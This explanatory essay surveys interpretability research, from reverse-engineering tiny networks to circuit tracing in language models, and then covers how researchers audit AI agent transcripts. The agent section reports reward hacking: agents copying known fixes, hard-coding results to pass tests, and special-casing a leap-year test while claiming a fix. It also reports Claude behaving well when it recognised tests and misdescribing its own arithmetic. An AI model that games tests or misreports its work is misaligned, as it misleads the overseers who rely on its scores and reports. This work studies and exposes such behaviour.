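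Jane Street describes how a university student named Alex solved the puzzle. He worked out the comparison from the weights of the last two layers, but the thousands of layers before them were too complicated to trace. He merged units that only passed a value along, which cut the network from about 2 million units to 75,000. He then gave the smaller network to programs that search for solutions, but they didn't find one either.

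Alex then noticed that the layer widths repeated 32 times and guessed that the network was calculating a hash. He ran some text through it, compared the values just before the final check with the results of common hash functions, and found that MD5 matched. The target hash was already visible in the weights, so he only had to find a text that produced it. The designers had made this easy by using two English words separated by a space. A list of the 10,000 most common words failed, but a longer list gave him the answer.

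On the way, Alex found a fault that Jane Street hadn't known about. The network gave the wrong hash for long texts. MD5 needs the length of the text in bits, stored as bytes, and a byte can't hold more than 255. A length of 384 should become the two bytes 128 and 1, because 128 + 1 × 256 = 384, but the network stored 384 in a single place. Alex took two days to match the network's units to the steps of an ordinary MD5 program and trace the error back to the first seven layers.

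Tests of the final output would almost certainly have missed this fault, because the output was 0 whether the hash was right or wrong. A computer could have found it quickly by comparing the network's hashes with those from a normal MD5 program, but only after someone had worked out that the network calculated MD5 and where it kept the result. The puzzle is also a favorable case for reading weights, because people designed the network to compute a known function exactly. Once Alex had guessed the function, he had a complete specification to compare the network with, which is seldom available for a trained network.

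### Explaining every part of a tiny network

In 2026 several groups worked on trained networks small enough that a complete explanation seemed possible. Bau Lab releases small networks for people to reverse-engineer in its monthly *Mech Interp Puzzles*. In Papailiopoulos's contest to build small networks that add numbers, the smallest successful network with hand-written weights had 10 parameters in April 2026, and the smallest trained one had 62. *57 Parameters Is All You Need* (Zarechnev, 2026) presents a smaller trained network and analyzes how its weights perform addition. The contest counts a number only once even if the network uses it in several places, so these counts make the networks look simpler than they are. A hand-written network shows that a design can add, but it is not evidence that a trained network uses the same method.

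In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which also funded the work on compact proofs, set a stricter standard for explaining a network. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks. ARC wants an explanation of each network to include an estimate of its accuracy, derived by reasoning about the weights, that is at least as precise as testing random inputs with the same amount of computing.

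The networks that ARC has studied most read a list of numbers one at a time and then give the position of the second-largest. With two numbers, that is the position of the smaller one. ARC wrote weights by hand for a 10-parameter network that does this perfectly. It has two units, and for the inputs 3 and 5 it works like this:

1. Read 3. The units get ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0.
2. Read 5. The first unit becomes ReLU(−3 + 0 + 5) = 2 and the second becomes ReLU(3 − 0 − 5) = 0.
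3. Score the positions. The first gets 2 − 0 = 2 and the second gets 0 − 2 = −2, so the network chooses the first position, where the 3 is.

For any two numbers, the first position's score is the second number minus the first, which explains every output the network can give.

The trained version of this network makes a mistake on about one in 13,000 inputs, and ARC explained why from the weights. For some inputs, the network multiplies the two numbers by factors that should be equal but differ by about 1 part in 2,000, then subtracts one result from the other. It can therefore choose wrongly when the numbers are almost the same. ARC calculated the error rate from the mismatch between the factors in a handful of steps, whereas measuring it by random testing would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

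Researchers at ARC studied a 32-parameter network that takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. They think they more or less fully understand it, and what they learned helped them write a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

ARC could not fully explain a 16-unit, 432-parameter network that reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. It found approximate descriptions for five of the units. One, for instance, records how far the latest number falls short of the largest so far. Most of the other 11 have too many connections to separate in this way. ARC used the same idea to write a 22-unit network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but most of the trained network's units don't correspond to any in the handwritten one.

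Readers made some progress in the post's comments, which appear under the title *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*. One commenter predicted the values of four units from the two largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. Another found that the network represents its answer differently depending on which of the two largest numbers comes first, and that ablating almost any unit badly hurts its accuracy. The ablation result is discouraging because it means an explanation can't ignore many units. Neither commenter had produced the estimate of accuracy that ARC asked for.

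Running this network by hand on any list of ten numbers takes about 2,600 multiplications, or a little over seven hours at ten seconds each. A person doing this would see every intermediate value, but nobody can yet explain from the weights why the network gets nearly 5% of lists wrong.

Computers can take over some of the search for an explanation, but probably not all of it. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, proved that finding the smallest circuit that gives the same output as the whole network is NP-hard, even if the outputs only have to match on a single input. A fast method that always works therefore almost certainly doesn't exist. They also proved that finding an approximate answer is infeasible in general. These results concern the worst case, and trained networks may be easier.

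## Hand-traced circuits in language models, 2025–2026

ARC could not fully explain a network with 432 parameters, and language models can have billions. Still, in 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic found ways to trace parts of language models. The OpenAI group trained small models in which nearly all the weights are zero, which leaves far fewer connections to follow. The Anthropic group traced a more readable substitute for an ordinary model. Both groups wrote down procedures that a person can run on paper, then tested them on the models themselves.

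### Training a model to be traceable

In an ordinary, or dense, language model, every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next, and most units take part in many unrelated behaviors. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remained nonzero.

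The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, a pruning program removed units by freezing them at their average values. It removed as many as it could while the model still gave the right continuation a probability of about 86%. The remaining units and the weights between them formed the circuit for that task.

Circuits from the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits from dense models that predicted code equally well. Ablating only the circuit made the model do much worse on the task.

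A small circuit can still be hard to understand, so Gao and colleagues chose three that looked simple and worked through them by hand.

### Closing a string

In Python, a string is text in quotation marks, and it must end with the same kind of mark that opened it, single or double. The model's circuit for selecting the closing mark has 12 nodes (places where the model holds a single number) and 9 weights.

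The circuit relies on an attention head, which calculates a query for the current token, and a key and value for every token so far. It multiplies the query by each key to get a score, then converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%, with high scores getting much larger shares. The head outputs the average of the values, weighted by these shares.

With made-up numbers, the circuit works like this:

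1. Early in the model, one unit detects opening quotation marks. It gives 1 for either kind and 0 for any other token. A second unit gives 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 for anything else.
2. A later attention head uses the first unit's number as the key and the second unit's as the value. Its query is always about the same, say 5.
3. If the head's output is positive, the model closes the string with a double mark. If it is negative, the model uses a single mark.

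Suppose the model's input is either `print("hello` or `print('hello`. Each is three tokens long, because the parenthesis and the quotation mark together form one token.

| Token | Key | Score | Share of attention | Value, double-quoted | Value, single-quoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| print | 0 | 0 | 0.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Parenthesis and quotation mark | 1 | 5 | 98.7% | 1 | −1 |
| hello | 0 | 0 | 0.7% | 0 | 0 |

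The output is 0.99 for the first string and −0.99 for the second, so the model closes each one correctly. The calculation takes a few minutes by hand, whereas computing one token with all of GPT-2 would take decades.

The same description fails on a longer piece of code that contains a finished double-quoted string and then an unfinished single-quoted one. Both opening marks have a key of 1, so each gets about half the attention. Their values of 1 and −1 cancel out, so the description gives no answer.

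The real model seems to do better. On ordinary code, Gao and colleagues found that the channel carrying the result was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero outside strings. The nine weights therefore probably leave out some way the model ignores finished strings. Part of that mechanism may be in the query, which isn't perfectly constant. Fixing the query at one value did about 18% as much damage to the model's predictions as removing it. The researchers are confident in their description only for the kind of code in their test task.

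### Counting brackets

The second circuit decides how to close a list. A flat list such as [a, b, c] ends with one closing bracket, while a nested list such as [ [a, b, c] ] ends with two. The model has to work out which kind of list it is in, and it does so in three steps:

1. **Detect:** each opening bracket produces a signal, say 1, and other tokens produce 0.
2. **Average:** an attention head gives every token an equal share of attention, so its output is the average of these signals over the whole text so far.
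3. **Compare:** a second head becomes active only if the average is above a threshold, and the model then closes the list with two brackets.

The flaw is in the second step. The number of opening brackets would be a reasonable guide to nesting, but the average also depends on the length of the text. The table again uses made-up numbers, with a threshold of 0.15.

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Closing brackets the circuit chooses | Correct number |
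|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | 1 | 2 |
| Flat list after a stray opening bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, the circuit misreads a nested list as soon as the text reaches 14 tokens, because 2/14 is about 0.143.

Gao and colleagues predicted two errors from the circuit and then produced them in the model. When they put a code comment with unmatched opening brackets before a flat list, the model closed the list with two brackets. When they made a nested list very long, the model closed it with one. They confirmed the long-list error in the unpruned model, and the error closely followed the falling value in the channel that stores the average.

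The long-list error also appeared in dense models of similar ability, so tracing one small, unusual model produced a useful test for ordinary ones. The shared error doesn't prove that the dense models also take an average, since a long text could cause it in some other way.

An automated evaluation could have found the long-list error by varying list length, which is an obvious test. But a tester who didn't know that the model averages over every token would have little reason to try a stray bracket in a comment, since comments don't affect what a Python program does.

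The description simplifies the model, however. It omits a part in the next layer that does much the same counting and amplifies the result. The researchers scaled up the first part's output to make up for the omission. To check this shortcut, they replaced the second part's output with a value calculated from the first part's output. This did about a sixth as much damage as removing the second part, so the two are mostly but not entirely redundant.

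### What the circuits cost

Each circuit took about one researcher-day, including the time to remove unnecessary nodes that the pruning program had missed. That is little time for a description that predicts new errors. But each description covers only a choice between two continuations, and the researchers chose three of the easier-looking tasks.

The third circuit, which was harder to trace, tracks whether a variable called `current` holds a set or a string, because Python uses different code to add to each. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code first gives it a value. When the name appears again, a second head finds the matching copy and retrieves the type. Gao and colleagues believe the model uses this method, but they say they only partly understand such circuits.

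Many connections also lie outside the traced parts. The main components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9. The six channels of the bracket circuit have 283 such connections, and the parts that its description leaves out have another 1,217. A connection that does nothing in the test task may matter in other code. The researchers thought the bracket circuit would be hard to trace without starting from examples of the task, so an auditor who doesn't already suspect a behavior would struggle to find its circuit by reading weights.

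The evidence for the circuits is weaker than it could be. It relies on freezing units at their average values, which is an easier test to pass than Causal Scrubbing, which swaps internal values. The circuits do not fully pass Causal Scrubbing.

The largest drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will probably never match the most advanced dense ones, and they haven't found a way to keep sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

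### Back to dense models

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes addressing this inefficiency by either finding more efficient ways to train readable models or extracting sparse circuits from existing dense ones.

Gao and colleagues made a first attempt at using a sparse model to study a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside the dense one, with "bridges" that translate the internal values of each into those of the other. In the sparse model, they found a channel that records the type of quotation mark. They worked out how to change its value from double to single and translated that change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

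Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked how much of a sparse model people could explain without choosing a task first. For one weight at a time, they set the weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. A rule might be that the weight matters when the current token is one of a certain group of numbers.

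Each rule then had to pass a test. Restoring a removed weight only where the rule applied had to undo at least 75% of the increase in the model's loss caused by removing it, and restoring it only where the rule didn't apply had to undo at most 25%. The rule also couldn't apply to more than half of all tokens. The table shows how many of the sampled nonzero weights had a rule that reliably passed on text the language model hadn't seen.

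| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 15% |
| A second sparse model, trained on stories | 9.6% |
| Dense version of the second model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

The abstract gives the share of nonzero weights with a reliable rule in sparse models as 12 to 31%, which matches none of the rates in the paper's main table. Even at 31%, most nonzero weights would lack a reliable rule. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes, so a person couldn't run the model from a list of these rules. In dense models, few weights have much effect alone, which suggests that a single weight is the wrong unit to study there.

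Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, looked for better units in dense models. They approximated a full grid of weights as the product of two grids that are mostly zeros. This creates intermediate units that each connect a few inputs to a few outputs. Researchers can rank these units by their importance to a task and ablate them one by one, without training a new model.

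At equal accuracy, this method used less than 1% as much data as the methods it was compared with, and it generally needed fewer connections to reproduce a behavior. Yan and colleagues applied it to models as large as Qwen3.5-27B (about 27 billion parameters), but there they replaced only one grid. They replaced all 48 attention and hidden-layer grids only in the smallest GPT-2, and had to adjust the new weights with further training. A circuit from one grid of a large model covers a tiny part of what the model does between reading a text and choosing a token. A circuit with fewer connections is easier to read, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand it.

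### Tracing 36 + 59

Anthropic's researchers approached dense models differently. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to build a replacement model and use it to draw an "attribution graph", a diagram of the steps that lead to one output token:

1. Train a second network to reproduce the outputs of the original model's hidden layers. It does this with features, units that are mostly inactive and tend to respond to something recognizable, such as a number ending in 6. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
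2. Run the original model on a prompt and record which features are active. Add a correction wherever the second network gets a value wrong, and copy the original's attention shares. The replacement now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
3. Draw an arrow from each active feature to every later one it affects. The strength of the arrow is the first feature's activity multiplied by the weight between them.
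4. Remove the features that contribute least to the output. This typically cuts their number to about a tenth while reducing the share of behavior that the graph explains by only 20%.
5. Label the remaining features, group similar ones and follow the arrows.

A computer does the first four steps. People do most of the fifth, because Ameisen and colleagues found human labels more reliable than automatic ones, and no automatic grouping method was good enough.

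"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025) uses an attribution graph to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph shows two main parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get something near 92. The other finds the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model then combines the two results. If "near 92" means 88 to 97, for example, the answer must be 95 because it is the only number in that range ending in 5.

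To check the graph, the researchers reversed some of the features in the original model. When they reversed those for the final 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit changed to 8, the last digit of 9 + 9. When they reversed those for the final 9, the model answered 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2. The two paths are therefore separate, as the graph shows, but the graph doesn't predict every answer.

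When asked how it added two numbers, Claude describes the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1, rather than the method found by tracing its circuits (Anthropic, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, 2025). Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

An auditor who ran the school method on paper would also get 95, and could easily conclude that the hand run was faithful. The two methods differ mainly in their likely mistakes. Forgetting to carry the 1 gives 85, while a poor estimate of the size could give either 85 or 105. Tests on many sums might reveal this difference, but a single correct answer can't distinguish the methods.

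Anthropic also traced some failures. One circuit makes Claude decline to answer questions by default, and features for familiar people and topics suppress it. If Claude recognizes a name but doesn't know much about the person, these features can still suppress the circuit, and Claude makes up an answer. When the researchers artificially activated these features, Claude fairly consistently said that Michael Batkin, a name it didn't know, plays chess. An automated evaluation could count invented answers without any tracing, but the trace gives evaluators a reason to include obscure questions about people with well-known names.

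In another case, the researchers gave Claude a hard mathematics problem with an incorrect hint. Claude wrote out plausible steps that led to the hinted answer, but the trace showed that it had worked backward from the hint. Someone checking only the written steps would have had to find the mathematical error to notice a problem.

### What the replacement model leaves unexplained

The replacement matches the original so well only because of the corrections. Without them, the largest replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original about 50% of the time. The researchers tested it only on tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher for ordinary text. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features failed to reproduce about 22% of the hidden layers' output, by the researchers' measure of error. The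 corrections that fill this gap appear in the graph as starting points for arrows, but the graph doesn't show what causes them.

The other large gap is in explaining attention. The replacement model copies the original's attention shares, so the graph can show what information moved from one token to another but not why. For the string circuit, such a graph would show that the opening quotation mark's type reached the last token, but not that a quote detector had selected it.

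A replacement model that gives the right output may still reach it by different steps, like the simplified versions of small networks that broke down on new inputs. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same change inside the original model and the replacement. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The replacement can also skip steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", an older kind of replacement showed a chain of seven features for Copenhagen, each activating the next, while the newer kind collapsed them into features in the first layer. That makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model uses the chain, the graph misrepresents how the model works.

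Anthropic estimated that a person needed a few hours to read a graph and understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. At three hours per output token, a 10,000-token answer would take 30,000 hours, or about 15 working years, even if longer prompts were no harder.

Some of this work may not need people. Researchers had already traced by hand a circuit that a model uses to answer questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model first activates features for Texas and then finds the capital, Austin. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. *ADAG* (2026) uses questions like this to test a fully automatic method that traces the features, sorts them into 64 groups and describes each group. The method could greatly reduce the work attribution graphs require, but a person relying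 on the descriptions would be reading one model's account of another instead of checking the steps.

### Can complete reverse-engineering scale?

Researchers disagree about whether such methods could ever explain a whole advanced model, which is what the field of mechanistic interpretability attempts. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for AI Frontiers, that developers should put fewer resources into this field.

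Their best argument is about compression. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might be a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, at least a billion times smaller. If an explanation that short captured everything the model does, they argue, developers could have built a much smaller model. A short explanation must therefore leave things out, mostly unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

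Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite earlier work at DeepMind, where researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that seemed to perform one task. Those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly, so the explanation was incomplete. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns of activity across many units at once, as meteorologists study weather systems instead of single molecules.

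The compression argument is convincing against short explanations of a whole model, but less convincing against explanations of a single behavior. The bracket circuit, which Gao and colleagues published six months later, can be described in three sentences, and that description predicted two unusual cases that the model gets wrong. The string circuit supports the argument better, since its short description fails when the code contains an earlier string with the other kind of quotation mark.

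Neel Nanda, whose group explained how a small network does modular addition, leads a team at Google DeepMind that has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. In the December talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argues for choosing research by whether it solves problems that matter for safety. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

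*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that partial understanding of a model can achieve a lot. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behavior on its existing tests fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it did. Researchers used one pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern of internal activity associated with recognizing a test. When they subtracted that pattern, the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need a circuit, and more elaborate methods based on features worked no better.

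The DeepMind team also lists technical obstacles. One is self-repair, in which other parts of a model make up for an ablated part, so a researcher who sees no change may wrongly conclude that the part did nothing. Another is that today's important behaviors often involve large models, long chains of reasoning and the use of tools, while most existing methods work best on short texts. The team calls complete reverse-engineering one bet among several, but it wants to judge the work by results on practical tasks. The tasks it accepts include designing inputs by hand to test whether researchers have understood a model, and the stray-bracket comment is a good example of such an input.

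Leo Gao, who led the OpenAI work, defended the ambitious goal a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao's best argument is that different explanations can predict the same behavior. A safe model and a model that behaves well to hide its aims may give identical answers to every test. Gao compares testing from outside to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time, which can give a misleading picture, and tracing the mechanism to using a proper debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once. Gao adds that developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working on a new kind of model.

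Gao also sees progress since 2022, when researchers explained a simple language task with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and didn't explain the hidden layers between them. The 2025 circuits explain behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and units. Gao acknowledges that the comparison favors the newer work, because the researchers trained new models to be readable, while the 2022 circuit came from an existing model. Gao's next goal is a fully readable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. Such a model might reveal patterns to look for in larger ones.

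Gao concedes that complete understanding may be impossible, and that every current method scores "precisely zero" on the strictest tests researchers can devise. Both sides accept that nobody has fully explained a language model. They disagree mainly about whether progress on small models is a good reason to expect progress on large ones. The 2026 results support Gao by showing that some of the work can be automated and that sparse units can be extracted from large dense models. But the doubters' case is supported by the fact that most nonzero weights still have no reliable description, even in models trained to be readable.

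A commenter on Gao's post raised a problem that more labor might not solve. To answer even one question about a model with certainty, a person has to show that no other part of the model could change the answer. This requires checking at least the connections that the description doesn't use, which number 32 for the string circuit and about 1,500 for the bracket circuit.

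## Reading the runs of AI agents, 2024–2026

Companies now use large language models as agents, which take many actions in a row to complete a task. An agent might search the web, edit a program and run it, choosing each step after seeing the result of the last. The models have too many connections for auditors to check them all or compute the agent's choices by hand, but auditors can trace its actions because the software around the agent records them.

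### What the record contains

This record, called a transcript or log, typically includes the task instructions, the agent's messages, its tool calls (such as commands and searches) and their results, according to the British government's AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, add that the log should show how the final answer was graded, since a grading error can make good work look like a failure.

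A transcript contains the network's input and output text, but none of the computation in between. If an agent remembers an answer from its training, the answer may appear without any steps leading to it. Written reasoning doesn't supply the missing computation. For example, Claude said it added 36 and 59 by the schoolbook method, but it had used a different one.

The log can also misrepresent what the agent did. Some graders replay the correct actions in the environment the agent used, and *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) points out that the replayed actions end up in the same log as the agent's own. Other graders run only if the agent ends the session in a certain way. Otherwise, the missing grade usually counts as a failure.

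### A run that passes its test

Suppose an agent has to fix a function that wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. Century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400.

| Step | Agent's action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the function | It answers yes for any year that divides by 4 |
| 2 | Runs the test | One check fails |
| 3 | Opens the test file | It checks only 1900, 2000 and 2024 |
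| 4 | Edits the function | It answers yes if the year divides by 4 and isn't 1900 |
| 5 | Runs the test again | All checks pass |
| 6 | Writes a summary | "Corrected the rule for century years" |

An automated evaluation records the pass at step 5, but someone reading the run can see the failure at step 4, where the new rule still gives the wrong answer for 2100. Step 3 is only a reason for suspicion, since programmers often read tests. Random testing would find the fault slowly because it affects only 5 of the 801 years from 1600 to 2400.

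Someone who read only the final code would also catch this. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked software maintainers to review AI-written fixes. Kirgis and colleagues report that the maintainers would have rejected half of the fixes that passed the tests. But if the agent had copied the correct rule from a published fix, the code would be correct, and only the transcript would show that the agent hadn't worked out the rule itself.

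### Agents that looked up the answer

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks (standard sets of scored tasks), completing 21,730 runs for about $40,000. They then had language models search 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks. In eight cases on a web-research benchmark, the agent had found the correct answer online, in a copy of the benchmark or in a paper. On the other two benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

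The researchers also searched transcripts from TAU-bench, which tests agents on airline customer service. They found that the agent software supplied with the benchmark included some of the benchmark's tasks as examples, so they discarded the results of runs they had already paid for.

The best-known leak was in SWE-bench, which gives agents real bugs from public software projects. The agent receives a description of the bug and the code as it was before the fix. Epoch AI explains that two sets of tests then check whether the bug is gone and everything else still works. In 2025, Jacob Kahn and colleagues reported that agents could see the project's later history, including the real fix. The benchmark's maintainers removed that history and made further repairs in early 2026.

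*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the history of the web framework Django and found the change that fixed the bug it was working on. The model confirmed that its copy of Django didn't have the change yet, displayed the fix, and wrote the same code, including the explanatory comment. The tests could show that the code worked, but not that the model had copied it.

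SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, had the same problem on a larger scale. Jain, at the coding-agent company Cursor, used a language model to audit 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 (*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*). In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the known fix, usually from the web. When Cursor removed the history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point.

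Reading the runs identified the shortcut, but correcting the score took a second run to measure how much the shortcut had raised it. By Jain's numbers, about 400 of the 637 successes relied on a retrieved fix, but the score fell by the equivalent of only about 100 tasks in the second run, so Opus could apparently have solved most of those 400 tasks without looking. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a model that had copied fixes on 351 of the tasks it solved. With the code-hosting site GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them.

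Looking things up is also a normal part of programming, so whether it counts as a fault depends on what the score is supposed to measure. Finding an existing fix might be the best thing for an agent to do at work, but it makes the result meaningless if the benchmark is meant to test whether the agent can work out a fix itself.

Misleading successes are much more common on some benchmarks than on others. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks. They found misleading successes in 67% of the passing runs they checked on Frontier Science, where agents mostly copied from the paper the question was based on, and none in several other sets of runs. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a new open model, describes a smaller audit in which a language model flagged 24 of 500 passes on a benchmark of command-line tasks. Counting those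 as failures would lower the new model's pass rate from 70.2% to 66.9%.

### Failures that weren't the agent's fault

Reading runs can also raise a score. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 agents on the airline benchmark, starting with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks where stronger agents did relatively worse. They gave language models the transcript, the agent's answer and the official answer, but not the grade, and asked whether the agent's answer should have counted as correct. Then they checked each case themselves.

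Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Another eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Excluding these tasks raised the average share that an agent got right five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%. Removing tasks that nearly every agent fails will always raise an average, so the reliability of the new figure depends on how well the researchers judged each fault. Another group had independently found many of the same faults, which supports their judgment.

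An agent can also score low because it is unwilling to do a task. The AI Security Institute studied 6,390 transcripts of agents attempting 71 hacking tasks. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy filter in 30%. A pass rate counts these attempts as failures, the same as attempts where the agent tried but lacked the skill.

### People attempting the agent's task

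A person can also find a faulty task by attempting it with only the instructions, files and tools that the agent gets. This is human emulation. If the instructions leave out something the grader requires, the person has to guess it, just as the agent did.

One SWE-bench Pro task was to write a program that lists the applications on a Mac. If the program couldn't read an application's name, it was supposed to use the name of the application's folder. Two agents therefore reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test required "Sample", and the instructions didn't mention removing the ".app" ending.

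Dan and colleagues looked for such faults in all 731 public tasks. One language model compared the instructions with the tests and the real fix, and this audit flagged 161 tasks after a person reviewed the results. Another model read the transcripts of failed runs and flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the audit had not flagged. As in the code inspection experiments, the two methods found different faults. Some appeared only when a capable agent wrote a reasonable solution and the test rejected it. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that researchers should keep studying a benchmark after agents score highly on it.

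Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours judging the flags, or about two hours per flagged task. The team kept a rewritten instruction only if a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the real fix, could work from the new text alone and write a solution that passed the hidden tests. The team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, many of them because of faults in the grading software.

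A person's success shows that a task is possible, but not that its instructions are complete. An experienced programmer might drop the ".app" out of habit, without noticing that the instructions don't include this step. A failure is even harder to interpret, since the person may lack the skill.

The tools matter too. One common agent program stops any command after 30 seconds, so a two-minute test has to run in the background. A person working in an ordinary terminal would never find this out.

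This kind of check also does little to find tests that are too easy to pass, because a person who is honestly trying to solve the task won't look for ways to cheat. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that 23 of 100 sampled tasks in the repaired benchmark still accepted a solution that language models judged to be false. In one task, a security option was supposed to reject untrusted arguments, but a version that rejected only the two arguments in the test passed.

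### Language models as readers

The AI Security Institute had 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel. One person spending five hours on each would need about 16 working years to read them all, so researchers use language models to select which ones people should read.

Kapoor and colleagues used Docent, a tool from the research organization Transluce. A user describes a behavior, such as cheating, and Docent helps turn the description into detailed rules. A language model applies the rules to every transcript, and the user can label individual runs and search or group the results. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* offers similar model-based scanners and can compare their results with human labels. In *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation describes using such tools to find cheating in its own tests.

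These readers make many mistakes. Mohl and colleagues built scanners for four kinds of benchmark fault and compared them with human judgments on 742 transcripts. The table shows the share of faulty runs each model flagged, then the share of its flags that were correct.

| Fault | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could reach the answer | 70%, 39% | 42%, 62% |
| Unclear answer format | 25%, 37% | 45%, 31% |
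| The task was easy to guess | 93%, 62% | 44%, 69% |
| Broken tools | 74%, 16% | 17%, 12% |

Suppose 30 of 1,000 runs have broken tools. At its current rates, GPT-5.4 would flag about 22 of them, miss about 8, and also flag about 107 sound runs. A person would then have about 129 transcripts to read instead of 1,000, but the flagging isn't accurate enough to certify a benchmark as sound.

Many of the false alarms came from missing context about a benchmark's purpose. GPT-5.4 often reported missing software as a fault in a benchmark where installing the software was part of the task. The human labels are also imperfect. The reviewers could see the scanners' output when they judged these transcripts, which may have made them agree with the scanners more often, and they sometimes disagreed with each other.

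Shao and colleagues did better with a more specific question. Their judge must establish that the agent could access the answer and used it, and that the grader gave credit for the result. An agent that opens a hidden file but ignores it doesn't count. On 53 hand-labeled runs, the judge caught 29 of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged two other runs. All the runs came from one benchmark, so the method may do worse elsewhere.

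To find out what a tool misses, someone has to read transcripts it didn't flag. Kapoor and colleagues checked a sample of the flagged ones, which can reveal false alarms but not how many faults the tool missed. Mohl and colleagues calculate that a person who catches 80% of faults must find none in about 75 randomly chosen transcripts to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% are faulty. For a scanner that catches only half of faults, the number is about 120.

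Some shortcuts look innocent even to a careful reader. Shao and colleagues describe a speed test that used the same inputs for a practice round and the timed round. The agent's program saved its results during practice and looked them up in the timed round. Saving results is normally good programming. It was a problem here only because the test reused its inputs, which a reader who has the transcript but not the test's code can't know.

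### Written reasoning as evidence

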